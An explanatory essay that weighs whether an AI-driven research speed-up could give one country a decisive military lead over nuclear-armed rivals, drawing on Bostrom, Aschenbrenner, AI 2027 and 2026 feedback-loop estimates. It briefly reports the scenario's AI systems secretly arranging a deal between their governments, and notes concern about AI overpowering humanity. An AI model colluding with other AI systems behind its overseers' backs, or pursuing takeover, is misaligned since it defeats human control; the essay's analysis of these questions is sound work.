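# Could an AI-driven military build-up outrun governments' decisions? How to judge the argument

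## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on AI strategy expect AI systems to speed up AI research and then weapons research. On this view, the country with the leading systems would gain a decisive military advantage within months. A rival country's government needs years to agree on new forces, pay for them and build them, so the rival would lose before it could react.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) popularized versions of this argument. Govind Pimpale writes in the blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much AI policy work assumes it without saying so. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) used it only for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. A slightly weaker definition is enough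 for judging the military claim, namely a lead that would let its holder defeat or coerce every rival with losses it would accept.

The claim's condition about cost matters most when the rival has nuclear weapons. A country could win every battle against such a rival and still lose several of its own largest cities, and few governments would accept those losses. So the claim depends mostly on whether the leader could carry out a disarming strike, an attack that destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

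### Why a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect

Nuclear-armed states deter attack by keeping the ability to retaliate after being hit, known as a second-strike capability. They protect it in several ways at once. Silos are underground launch tubes of concrete and steel. An attacker can find them on satellite images, but they are hardened and numerous, and each one takes at least one accurate warhead to destroy. Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry a missile. They have little armour and survive by moving, so an attacker has to know where each one is at the moment of the strike. Submarines hide in the ocean, and a single one can carry dozens of warheads. Russia and China keep all three kinds, while the United States relies on silos, submarines and bombers. States use a mixture because a better way of finding mobile launchers, for example, would do little to help an attacker find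 submarines.

An attacker needs very high odds against each launcher to be confident of avoiding retaliation. If the rival has 200 launchers of all kinds and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, two launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 13 per cent (0.99 to the power of 200). If the odds improve to 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of retaliation. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Real failures would probably be linked, because a flaw in the method for tracking submarines would spare several submarines together. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

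The strike also has to hit everything at about the same time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a rival whose sensors detect it may launch on warning, that is, fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land. An attack that hit the launchers one by one over a day or two would give the rival a strong reason to fire whatever it had left.

An attacker has options other than destroying every launcher. According to Pimpale, deterrence depends on leaders who are able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive to carry it out, and retaliation that hurts the attacker in a way it cares about. An attacker could try to kill the rival's leaders before they give the order, or build missile defences and shelters good enough to absorb the few warheads that get through. But nuclear states have thought about the danger to their leaders for decades, and can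 authorise commanders in advance to fire. Missile defences and shelters on that scale would also take a great deal of building.

So the rival does not have to match the leader's technology, as long as a modest number of its old weapons would survive or the leader fears that they might. A large lead in AI would matter little in this contest until someone used it to develop a way to find, destroy or block those weapons.

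### Deciding is fast, buying is slow

The claim that governments are too slow often draws on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what is happening, picks a manoeuvre and flies it, then starts again because the situation has changed. The pilot who completes the cycle faster leaves his opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd later extended the idea from dogfights to whole campaigns. He put most weight on orientation, because a pilot who misreads the situation will choose badly however quickly he decides.

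A government has a decision loop of the same shape. Its intelligence agencies notice a change, analysts and ministers argue about what the change means, leaders decide, and the armed forces act. With a new capability in somebody else's data centre, the early steps are probably where the time goes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe the worry that AI progress could accelerate inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results, so that outsiders would have little to observe. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, under human direction and checking, so it serves better as a map of positions than as independent evidence for any of them.)

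The last two steps can take much less time when a government uses forces it already has than when it buys new ones. President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and the US Navy's blockade was in force on 24 October. An order to launch on warning would have to come within minutes. The US Navy's programme to put nuclear missiles on submarines took nearly four years, from late 1956 to the first patrol in November 1960, even though it was a crash effort with strong political backing.

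A fast response is one a government can give with existing forces in hours to weeks, such as dispersing launchers, raising the alert level or making threats. A slow response needs new forces, which the government has to fund, build and field, usually over years.

The four-sentence argument does not distinguish slow responses from fast ones. Its premise, that rival governments take years, is true of slow responses, but its conclusion, that the rival loses before it can react, requires fast responses to fail as well. They might fail if the rival does not know it is in danger and so does not disperse anything, or if the leader's new technique can find dispersed launchers. But the slowness of defence ministries is not evidence that either would happen.

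*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a thought experiment to illustrate the worry that humans are too slow. It imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 replayed at ten times the speed. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A second version is closer to the military argument because technology speeds up relative to people. The century's inventions arrive on their historical dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

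It seems right that decisions would get worse under such conditions. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 deliberations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the group towards a much riskier course. But leaders who decide badly can still react. Leaders of nuclear-armed states already face the possibility of having about 20 minutes to decide, and have built warning systems and prepared orders for it. Haste here makes a mistaken launch more likely, which is a grave danger but nearly the opposite of failing to react. Forethought also expects progress to speed up unevenly, with smaller gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments.

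### Where the idea comes from

The research half of the argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The term now usually means rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI.

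Good, a statistician then working at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reproduced the passage in *Technological Singularity*, together with Good's failed forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The passage doesn't estimate how long the explosion would take or mention one country getting ahead of another. The terms "within months" and "decisive" entered the argument later.

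Bostrom's book is the main source for both. He asked how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far beyond all of humanity, a step that he and others call the takeoff. He sorted the possibilities into three classes by what people could do in the time available. Katja Grace's reading notes *Superintelligence 6* (2014) give the same classes.

| Bostrom's class | Length of the takeoff | What people could do meanwhile |
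|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties and ways to enforce them |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems to the problem, with too little time to develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans made beforehand, if that |

The military argument belongs in the middle row because its timescale is "within months". This is a slight problem for the argument, because Bostrom thought people could still use their existing systems on that timescale, and a nuclear-armed state's existing systems include its missiles and submarines.

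Writers use different labels for the same takeoff speed, which causes confusion. Bostrom calls a takeoff of several months moderate. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast, because they count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. Pimpale, extrapolating from today's language models, expects a takeoff of months to years and calls that slow. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may expect it to take the same number of months, so it is safer to ask for the number.

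Bostrom expected AI to improve quickly. He reasoned that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it, which he called optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he called recalcitrance. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, a point he called the crossover, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Growth then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as steeply.

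He then showed how a modest lead could become a large one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest competitor is six months behind. The leader would reach strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the competitor reached even the crossover. Bostrom suggested that the leader could use this advantage to disable the competing projects for good. This is the clearest precursor of the claim about months. But the calculation compares only the two AI projects. It leaves out how long the leader would need to build something that could find a submarine, which is a large omission when the competitor's government has nuclear weapons.

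Grace did not find Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff convincing, even on its own terms. Her main doubt was about how a project would come to supply most of its own inputs. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, for example, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the improvement would save them about 0.05 per cent of their time, which is a very weak feedback loop. She said that the conclusion might still be true, but that Bostrom's chapter had not established it. Her example dates from a time when AI systems did almost none of the work of AI research, so it is now more useful for showing what to measure than for estimating how strong the feedback is.

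Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different point in the discussion under Grace's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, which needs heavy investment in personnel and equipment. If Christiano is right, surprise matters nearly as much as speed, and a leader whose progress everyone can follow is in a much weaker position than one would expect from its rate of research.

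### Four lengths of time

Judging the argument requires estimating several durations. Research time is how long AI-assisted research would take to produce a design that could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Fielding time is how long it would take to turn the finished design into a tested force large enough to matter. The rival's response time is how long the rival would take to notice, interpret, decide and act.

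The leading country's government also needs time to decide, since someone has to approve the weapon, pay for it and order its use. This is the delay people most often forget. Pimpale recalls that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s the United States could have struck the Soviet Union with little fear of nuclear retaliation. Several senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise, Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead, and the United States lost its advantage without using it.

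If all four clocks start on the day the leader's research begins to accelerate, the argument holds only when

research time + fielding time + leader's own delay < rival's response time.

The left-hand side may be shorter than a plain sum, because a government can start building factories or making decisions before the research is done. The right-hand side includes any period in which the rival notices nothing. The leader has years if only a slow response could save the rival, but if a fast response would be enough, it has only as long as it can keep the rival from understanding what is happening, plus perhaps a few days.

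## Which version of the claim is being made

The comparison of times gives an answer only with specific durations, and people who make the argument assume very different ones. Some mean that a lead of a few months in AI would be enough to win a war. Others mean that armed forces without advanced AI would fall hopelessly behind some years after it arrives, or that a government ordering ships for the 2060s is planning for conditions that won't exist. Each claim needs its own evidence, because it is easy to defend the mildest and end up believing the most dramatic.

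### Aschenbrenner's time spans

Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, makes the military argument in a chapter on competition with China. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers. He thinks a country that put them to work on weapons would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He gives different timescales for different consequences.

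| Aschenbrenner's claim | Time he gives | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has an advantage like the US-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991 | One to three years | The gap between the two countries' AI |
| The leader has complete dominance, even over nuclear forces | "A couple years" | The gap between the two countries' AI |
| The first superintelligences are enough, before anyone deploys them widely | Months | The gap, if the intelligence explosion is rapid |
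| Militaries without superintelligence are hopelessly outclassed | "A matter of years" | Time after superintelligence arrives |
| The leader's economy dwarfs those of its rivals | At most a decade | Time after robots take over labour |

Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He qualifies the military consequence with "perhaps". He also relies on the idea of a decisive lead when he doubts that an arms-control treaty could hold, because a country that broke the treaty might get months ahead and stay ahead.

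The means he describes depend on the length of the lead. For a lead of a couple of years, he argues that the leader could destroy a nuclear arsenal, and he lists better sensors for finding submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones that sabotage weapons on the ground, and missile defences with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. For a lead of months, he lists hacking that shuts down the rival's military, smaller drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and biological weapons. This second list does not include finding submarines, and hacking is the only item on it that needs no physical production.

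Aschenbrenner's longer estimate is arithmetically consistent. A century of progress in under a decade is a little more than ten years of progress per year. He puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years, so at that pace a country would need to be two to three years ahead to match it. For a six-month lead to be worth as much, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than it did in the twentieth century, and for a two-month lead, 120 to 180 times faster. These rates are far above his own figure, and they apply to working weapons, where progress may lag well behind AI software.

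### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition beat it in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. None of this was exotic, and he is right that a country with such a lead would not need miraculous weapons to win overwhelmingly against an army of similar size.

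But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could not inflict heavy losses on the coalition. A single nuclear warhead on a port full of arriving troops would have raised the coalition's deaths from 292 to many thousands. The hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers, the part of the war that most resembled a disarming strike, went badly. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky and searched for weeks, but analysts afterwards could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Iraq was still firing missiles in the last days of the war.

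Iraq also had too little time to adapt. The coalition had developed its weapons over decades, and its units already had them when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq then had five and a half months, under a trade embargo, before the bombing began, which was enough time to dig trenches but not to develop a defense against stealth aircraft. The war is therefore evidence about what happens once a country has superior weapons in the field, but not about how long it takes to get them there. Even with weapons it already owned, the coalition used those months to move its forces into place, and it then bombed for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war. Russia and China, by contrast, already have forces built to survive a first strike, and they could keep adapting them for as long as the leader's research and fielding lasted.

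Aschenbrenner treats nuclear weapons separately. His nearest real-world evidence on them is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reported shooting down 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. At that rate about three get through, which is a successful defence against conventional explosives but could mean three destroyed cities if the warheads were nuclear.

### A lead of months in *AI 2027*

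*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the same worry into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. By August 2027 in the story, AI systems dominate AI research, and American defence officials have begun to take old hypotheticals seriously, such as whether AI could become so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The question frightens officials, and the story never answers it. China is then two months behind. OpenBrain's research is running at 25 times its unaided speed, so two months equal about four years of ordinary progress in AI algorithms, which helps to explain why both governments treat so small a gap as an emergency.

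Nobody in *AI 2027* then uses the lead to disarm anybody. In the ending where the United States races on, its lead grows to three months and the White House turns down China's offer of a pause. Both countries spend 2028 building robot factories and weapons. By 2029 both have drone swarms, new missile interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept, and they agree to stop. This is poor evidence about what a real lead would do, because the two countries' AI systems secretly arrange the deal to avoid having to fight each other. Still, it is wrong to cite the scenario as an example of a lead of months deciding a war, because the country that was behind had time to build an arsenal.

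The scenario came out in April 2025. Its authors have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of very advanced AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They have also checked its pace against events several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early in the year by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put real progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. It judged wrong the forecast that the Chinese state would merge its AI companies into one effort in mid-2026. The forecast that China's best models would be about six months behind held up well, since one index of capabilities gave a gap of about seven months.

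In both earlier gradings, reality lagged behind the scenario on the speed-up due to AI, but that changed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think it likely that in 2027 a company will prefer a research staff made up only of AI systems to the best human researchers working without AI, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They wrote in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

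Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it was proprietary. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in practice than the scenario or the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

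These gradings all cover AI companies and their research. Nobody can yet grade the scenario's arms build-up, which takes place in 2028 and 2029. The starting date also matters less than the attention it gets would suggest, because the military argument depends on how long each step takes once the acceleration begins. If the intelligence explosion came in 2027 rather than 2030, rivals would have less time to prepare for it, but factories would not be built any faster.

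### Four claims under one slogan

The slogan covers at least four claims, which differ in what is supposed to decide the contest.

| Version | The claim | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Hacking alone disables the rival's forces, including its nuclear forces | Attackers can reach isolated command systems and keep all of them out of action together |
| New weapons | AI designs ways to find, destroy or block nuclear weapons, and the leader fields them quickly | The designs work against every kind of launcher, and testing and production take little time |
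| Industry | Automated factories let the leader outproduce the rival | Very fast growth lasts for years, and the rival can neither match nor interrupt it |
| Obsolescence | Forces that governments plan over decades are out of date before delivery | Technology changes faster than governments can buy equipment |

Aschenbrenner's essay contains the first three, which is one reason its time spans vary so much. Other writers give no time span. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR quoted in Mother Jones, expects the AI systems that emerge from a research feedback loop to develop novel weapons "very quickly". Her prediction belongs with the new-weapons version, although her concern is AI systems overpowering humanity rather than one country overpowering another. A reader can't test it without knowing how many months she means by "very quickly".

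### The test

Splitting the rival's response time into its steps makes it easier to see where the versions differ. Counting from the start of the leader's programme, when its research begins to accelerate, the claim holds only if

R + F + G < N + D + A

R, F and G are the leader's research time, its fielding time and its own government's delay. For the rival, N is the time until its government notices and understands the danger, D is the time it takes to decide on a response, and A is the time it takes to carry out that response.

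Steps on either side can overlap, so each sum is an upper limit. Suppose research takes 12 months, fielding 24 and approval 6, for a total of 42 months end to end. If the government settles the approvals during research and starts building factories in month 6 on a half-finished design, the force could be ready in month 30. It cannot be ready before month 24, because overlapping never gets the total below the longest step. Starting early is also risky, since a late design change may mean rebuilding the factories. The order to strike can hardly overlap with anything, because few leaders would give it before seeing the test results.

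The two sides also add up their alternatives differently. The leader has to deal with silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so the slowest of these projects sets its date. The rival needs only one answer that works, so the quickest one sets its date:

rival's time = the smallest N + D + A among the answers that would be enough

A rival's answer is enough if it leaves the leader facing retaliation it would not accept, or if it stops the leader's programme. Suppose a rival could disperse its launchers within three weeks of the programme's start, attack the leader's data centres within six months, or field a new class of submarine in twelve years. If dispersal is enough, the rival needs only three weeks to respond, and the twelve years don't matter. If the leader has learned to track dispersed launchers, dispersal is no longer enough, and the rival needs six months instead. A new weapon therefore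 helps the leader by removing the rival's answers, and the claim about years is true only when no quick answer is left.

N also differs between responses. A government can disperse launchers on a suspicion and bring them home the following week, but it would want much stronger evidence before it bombed another country's data centres. Even so, some people who find the argument persuasive do discuss such attacks. Aschenbrenner, in a footnote, expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy has turned superintelligence into a sufficient physical advantage. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, imagines China learning that America will reach superintelligence three months before it does, and having to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic such as striking American data centres. He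 assumes that everybody sees the danger coming, so the rival can prepare before the leader's programme starts, and N is zero or negative.

The rival may not need to respond at all. If the submarines it routinely keeps on patrol would survive whatever the leader builds, its response time is zero, and the leader can't beat that by doing research faster.

Talk about a lead of so many months does make sense in one special case. Suppose the rival's only sufficient answer is to build the same thing by the same route, g months behind. Both sides then need R and F, the two cancel, and what remains is

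G < g

If the leader is two months ahead, its government has two months to decide on a strike and finish it. Bostrom's calculation with two competing AI projects has this structure, as do most arguments that rest only on the size of the lead. This case assumes that the rival's existing forces are already useless. It also assumes that having the new weapon protects a state, which is often false. For example, a method for finding the leader's submarines would not hide the rival's own.

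### How each version changes the terms

In the software version F nearly disappears, because copying a program costs little and takes almost no time, so this version suits a claim about months better than the others do. N could last until the attack itself, since a good intrusion stays hidden. But R has to include finding a way into the particular networks that matter, and a rival can isolate those. In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027, but they do no serious damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside connections. The attackers' AI at that stage is slightly worse than the best human hackers, so *AI 2027* may well assume that later systems would do better. Still, the defence in the story only requires disconnecting the site, which is awkward for the software version.

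Hacking also disables equipment without destroying it. The leader would have to keep every nuclear unit silent at once, then either strike them all with ordinary weapons during the outage or force a surrender before it ended. A submarine captain who already has authority to fire does not need a working network. And a government that suddenly lost contact with its forces might conclude that an attack had begun, in which case D and A could be a matter of minutes. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects hacking to be among the first AI skills that matter between states, partly because it needs no laboratory or special materials. He also expects governments to step in when they see it. A rival that had already been through a hacking scare could isolate its systems well before the leader's hackers reached full strength.

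The new-weapons version keeps R and F at full length, and each lasts until the leader can deal with all three kinds of launcher. The argument then depends on which of the rival's answers the weapons remove. Sensors that follow mobile launchers remove dispersal, and drones already lying beside the launchers remove a quick launch. Missile defences reduce the effect of whatever the rival manages to fire, but the arithmetic on Iran's attack suggests they would have to be much better than 99 per cent to do this alone. The leader would need several of these weapons to work on the same day. It would also have to decide, in peacetime, whether to place sabotage devices inside a nuclear-armed country. That decision probably lengthens G, and N would end immediately if the rival found a single device.

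An industrial build-up takes years. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at equal size and the leader grew at 30 per cent a year and the rival at 3, the leader's would be 1.3 times as large after one year, about 3 times after five and about 10 times after ten. The gap would not be decisive in the first few months. Satellites can detect factories and power stations, so N is short, and the rival could use threats, bargaining or attacks while the factories were still being built. Growth might be much faster if robots built more robots, although Alexander himself doubts the scenario's assumption that superintelligence could convert existing industry in about a year. But greater output alone does not disarm a rival. The United States has an economy hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, and American presidents still have to take North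 Korea's small arsenal seriously.

The obsolescence version sets A at decades, because it considers only the forces that a rival plans, orders and waits for. The inequality then holds at almost any rate of progress, since ten years of research, fielding and political delay are shorter than a thirty-year shipbuilding plan. This is probably the best supported of the four claims, and it gives governments a good reason to buy equipment they can modify. But it applies just as much to the leader's own orders, and it uses the rival's slowest response when the test requires the quickest. Out-of-date equipment can also still work. The United States keeps Minuteman III missiles in its silos, and that type entered service in 1970. To conclude that obsolescence would disarm a rival, one has to add that the old forces would stop working as a deterrent. The argument then becomes the new-weapons version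 and needs the same evidence.

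## How fast AI could speed up research, and whether weapons research would follow

Every version of the claim needs a value for R, the leader's research time. People who expect R to be short usually argue that AI systems will speed up research on AI, then assume that research on sensors, missiles and submarines will speed up by a similar amount. There is some evidence about the speed of AI research, most of it from 2026, but hardly any about weapons research.

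### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to *AI 2027*, compares two versions of the same AI company with the same computing power. One uses AI in its research, and the other may not use any AI system built after 2024. If the first gets as far in one week as the second does in five, its progress multiplier is 5. The measure covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI system that wrote code instantly could still give a company only a fairly modest multiplier.

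At a research multiplier of 10, one month yields ten months of ordinary progress, which *AI 2027* rounds to a year. But the multiplier measures how fast research goes, not how much is left to discover. Suppose that at the ordinary pace, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year, and researchers would run out of ways to halve it after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and they would run out after 18 to 37 days.

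The summary page of AI 2027 lists five milestones with rising multipliers. The last column below, from Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the time human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra chips.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
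| Superhuman remote worker | Between August and November 2027 | 100 | Part of the 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

(The supplement uses 5 instead of 4 for the superhuman coder.)

These numbers reproduce the scenario's dates fairly well. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher, so 11 is a reasonable middle value, and four years divided by 11 is a little over four months. By the same method, 19 years becomes about three months and 95 years becomes less than two. The total is about nine months, which matches the time from March to December. The forecast therefore requires AI systems to do 118 years of human research in nine months.

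The inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. If the true figure for the 19-year step were 380 years, that step would take nearly five calendar years, even with the multipliers unchanged. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

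### Why computing power slows things down

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power, and the scenario attributes about half of recent progress to each. Its multipliers apply only to algorithms. In the scenario's June 2027, algorithmic progress runs at 10 times its normal speed while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. Half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5, close to the scenario's overall speed-up of about 5.

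The same calculation reduces how much progress the American lead in the story represents. At a multiplier of 25, a two-month lead looked like four years of progress in algorithms. The overall speed-up, which also counts chips, is 13, so the lead amounts to a little over two years of overall progress.

Limited computing power also slows the algorithmic half, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but they expect research as a whole to go only about five times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If coding took half of researchers' time, making it 100 times faster would not quite double the overall pace, since the other half would take as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise their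 estimate from about two times to five partly because teams would no longer have to spread their chips over several projects to keep the chips busy while somebody writes code.

*AI 2027* uses the same reasoning later in the story. By September the company has 300,000 AI researchers, each better than any human and thinking about 50 times faster. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because there is not enough computing power to run all their experiments.

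Critics doubt that the multipliers could rise much higher than that. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the forecast fits well over a century of work into a short time, which requires almost every part of the research process to speed up together. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what it would take to speed up research 2,500 times if chips were scarce. AI systems might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid the bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, but each would be a remarkable achievement on its own.

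Large multipliers may still be possible. Nobody has seen what 300,000 superhuman researchers could do, and they might find ways to learn from very small experiments. But the multipliers above 50 depend on AI systems needing far less computing power per discovery, and there is little evidence yet on whether they would.

### When the feedback keeps itself going

An intelligence explosion depends on AI systems improving AI faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. A high multiplier at one moment does not guarantee that this will happen, because easy discoveries run out.

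If a company with a fixed number of chips used only AI systems as researchers, halving the computing power each one needs would let it run twice as many. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses Ajeya Cotra's labels for the two possible outcomes. Progress accelerates ("foom") if the improvement in software raises research output more than proportionally, and slows down ("fizzle") if it raises output less than proportionally.

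Small differences in how long each doubling of software efficiency takes can greatly change the total time. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months and make the software roughly a thousand times more efficient. If each takes 20 per cent more time, the same ten doublings take 13 years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the faster outcome is possible even without additional chips. They look at how much extra research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past, which suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing algorithms often takes a lot of computing power, but they think companies could find ways around both obstacles. *The software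 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. It describes the data as weak and the models as badly specified, and argues for targeted experiments instead.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues when outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, stop growing. They think even fully automated research could run into diminishing returns or a shortage of something the machines need, so they reject Good's view that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an explosion.

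Their calculation can be read as a loop that starts with one extra point of AI capability on an index that Epoch AI maintains.

1. One extra point makes AI research more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived.
2. More productive research improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 9 per cent more research effort eventually gives about 9 per cent more efficiency.
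3. Better algorithms raise capability. On their figures, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points, so 9 per cent more adds about 0.6 of a point.

Each point therefore leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the feedback dies down. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to lead to more than one further point, which requires a productivity gain of at least 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way, though the productivity gain per point has been rising.

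A feedback loop can matter even if each point of improvement produces only another 0.6 of a point. That 0.6 produces another 0.36, which produces about 0.2, and so on, until one point from outside the loop has become about two and a half. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this more generally, with a model in which improvements compound from one development cycle to the next above a threshold, but progress can be rapid below it too. A system can also cross the threshold before anybody sees progress speed up, which would be a problem for a government watching for signs of acceleration.

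A plausible change in a single input can move the threshold a lot, and can reverse the conclusion that the loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 10 times a year. Using 10 and keeping their other figures lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so the estimated 9 per cent is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so total research effort may have grown faster than threefold. If it grew fivefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent.

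In a note on the work (METR, 2026), two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One of those reasons is that AI may help with only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI improves only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could help with the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect bigger gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, than in designing new kinds of model. A growth spurt might still last long enough to worry a rival, but its early months would not be a reliable guide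 to later progress.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Measurements from inside companies suggest a multiplier far below the scenario's later values. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August Risk Report. Claude, the company's AI model, was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. The company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

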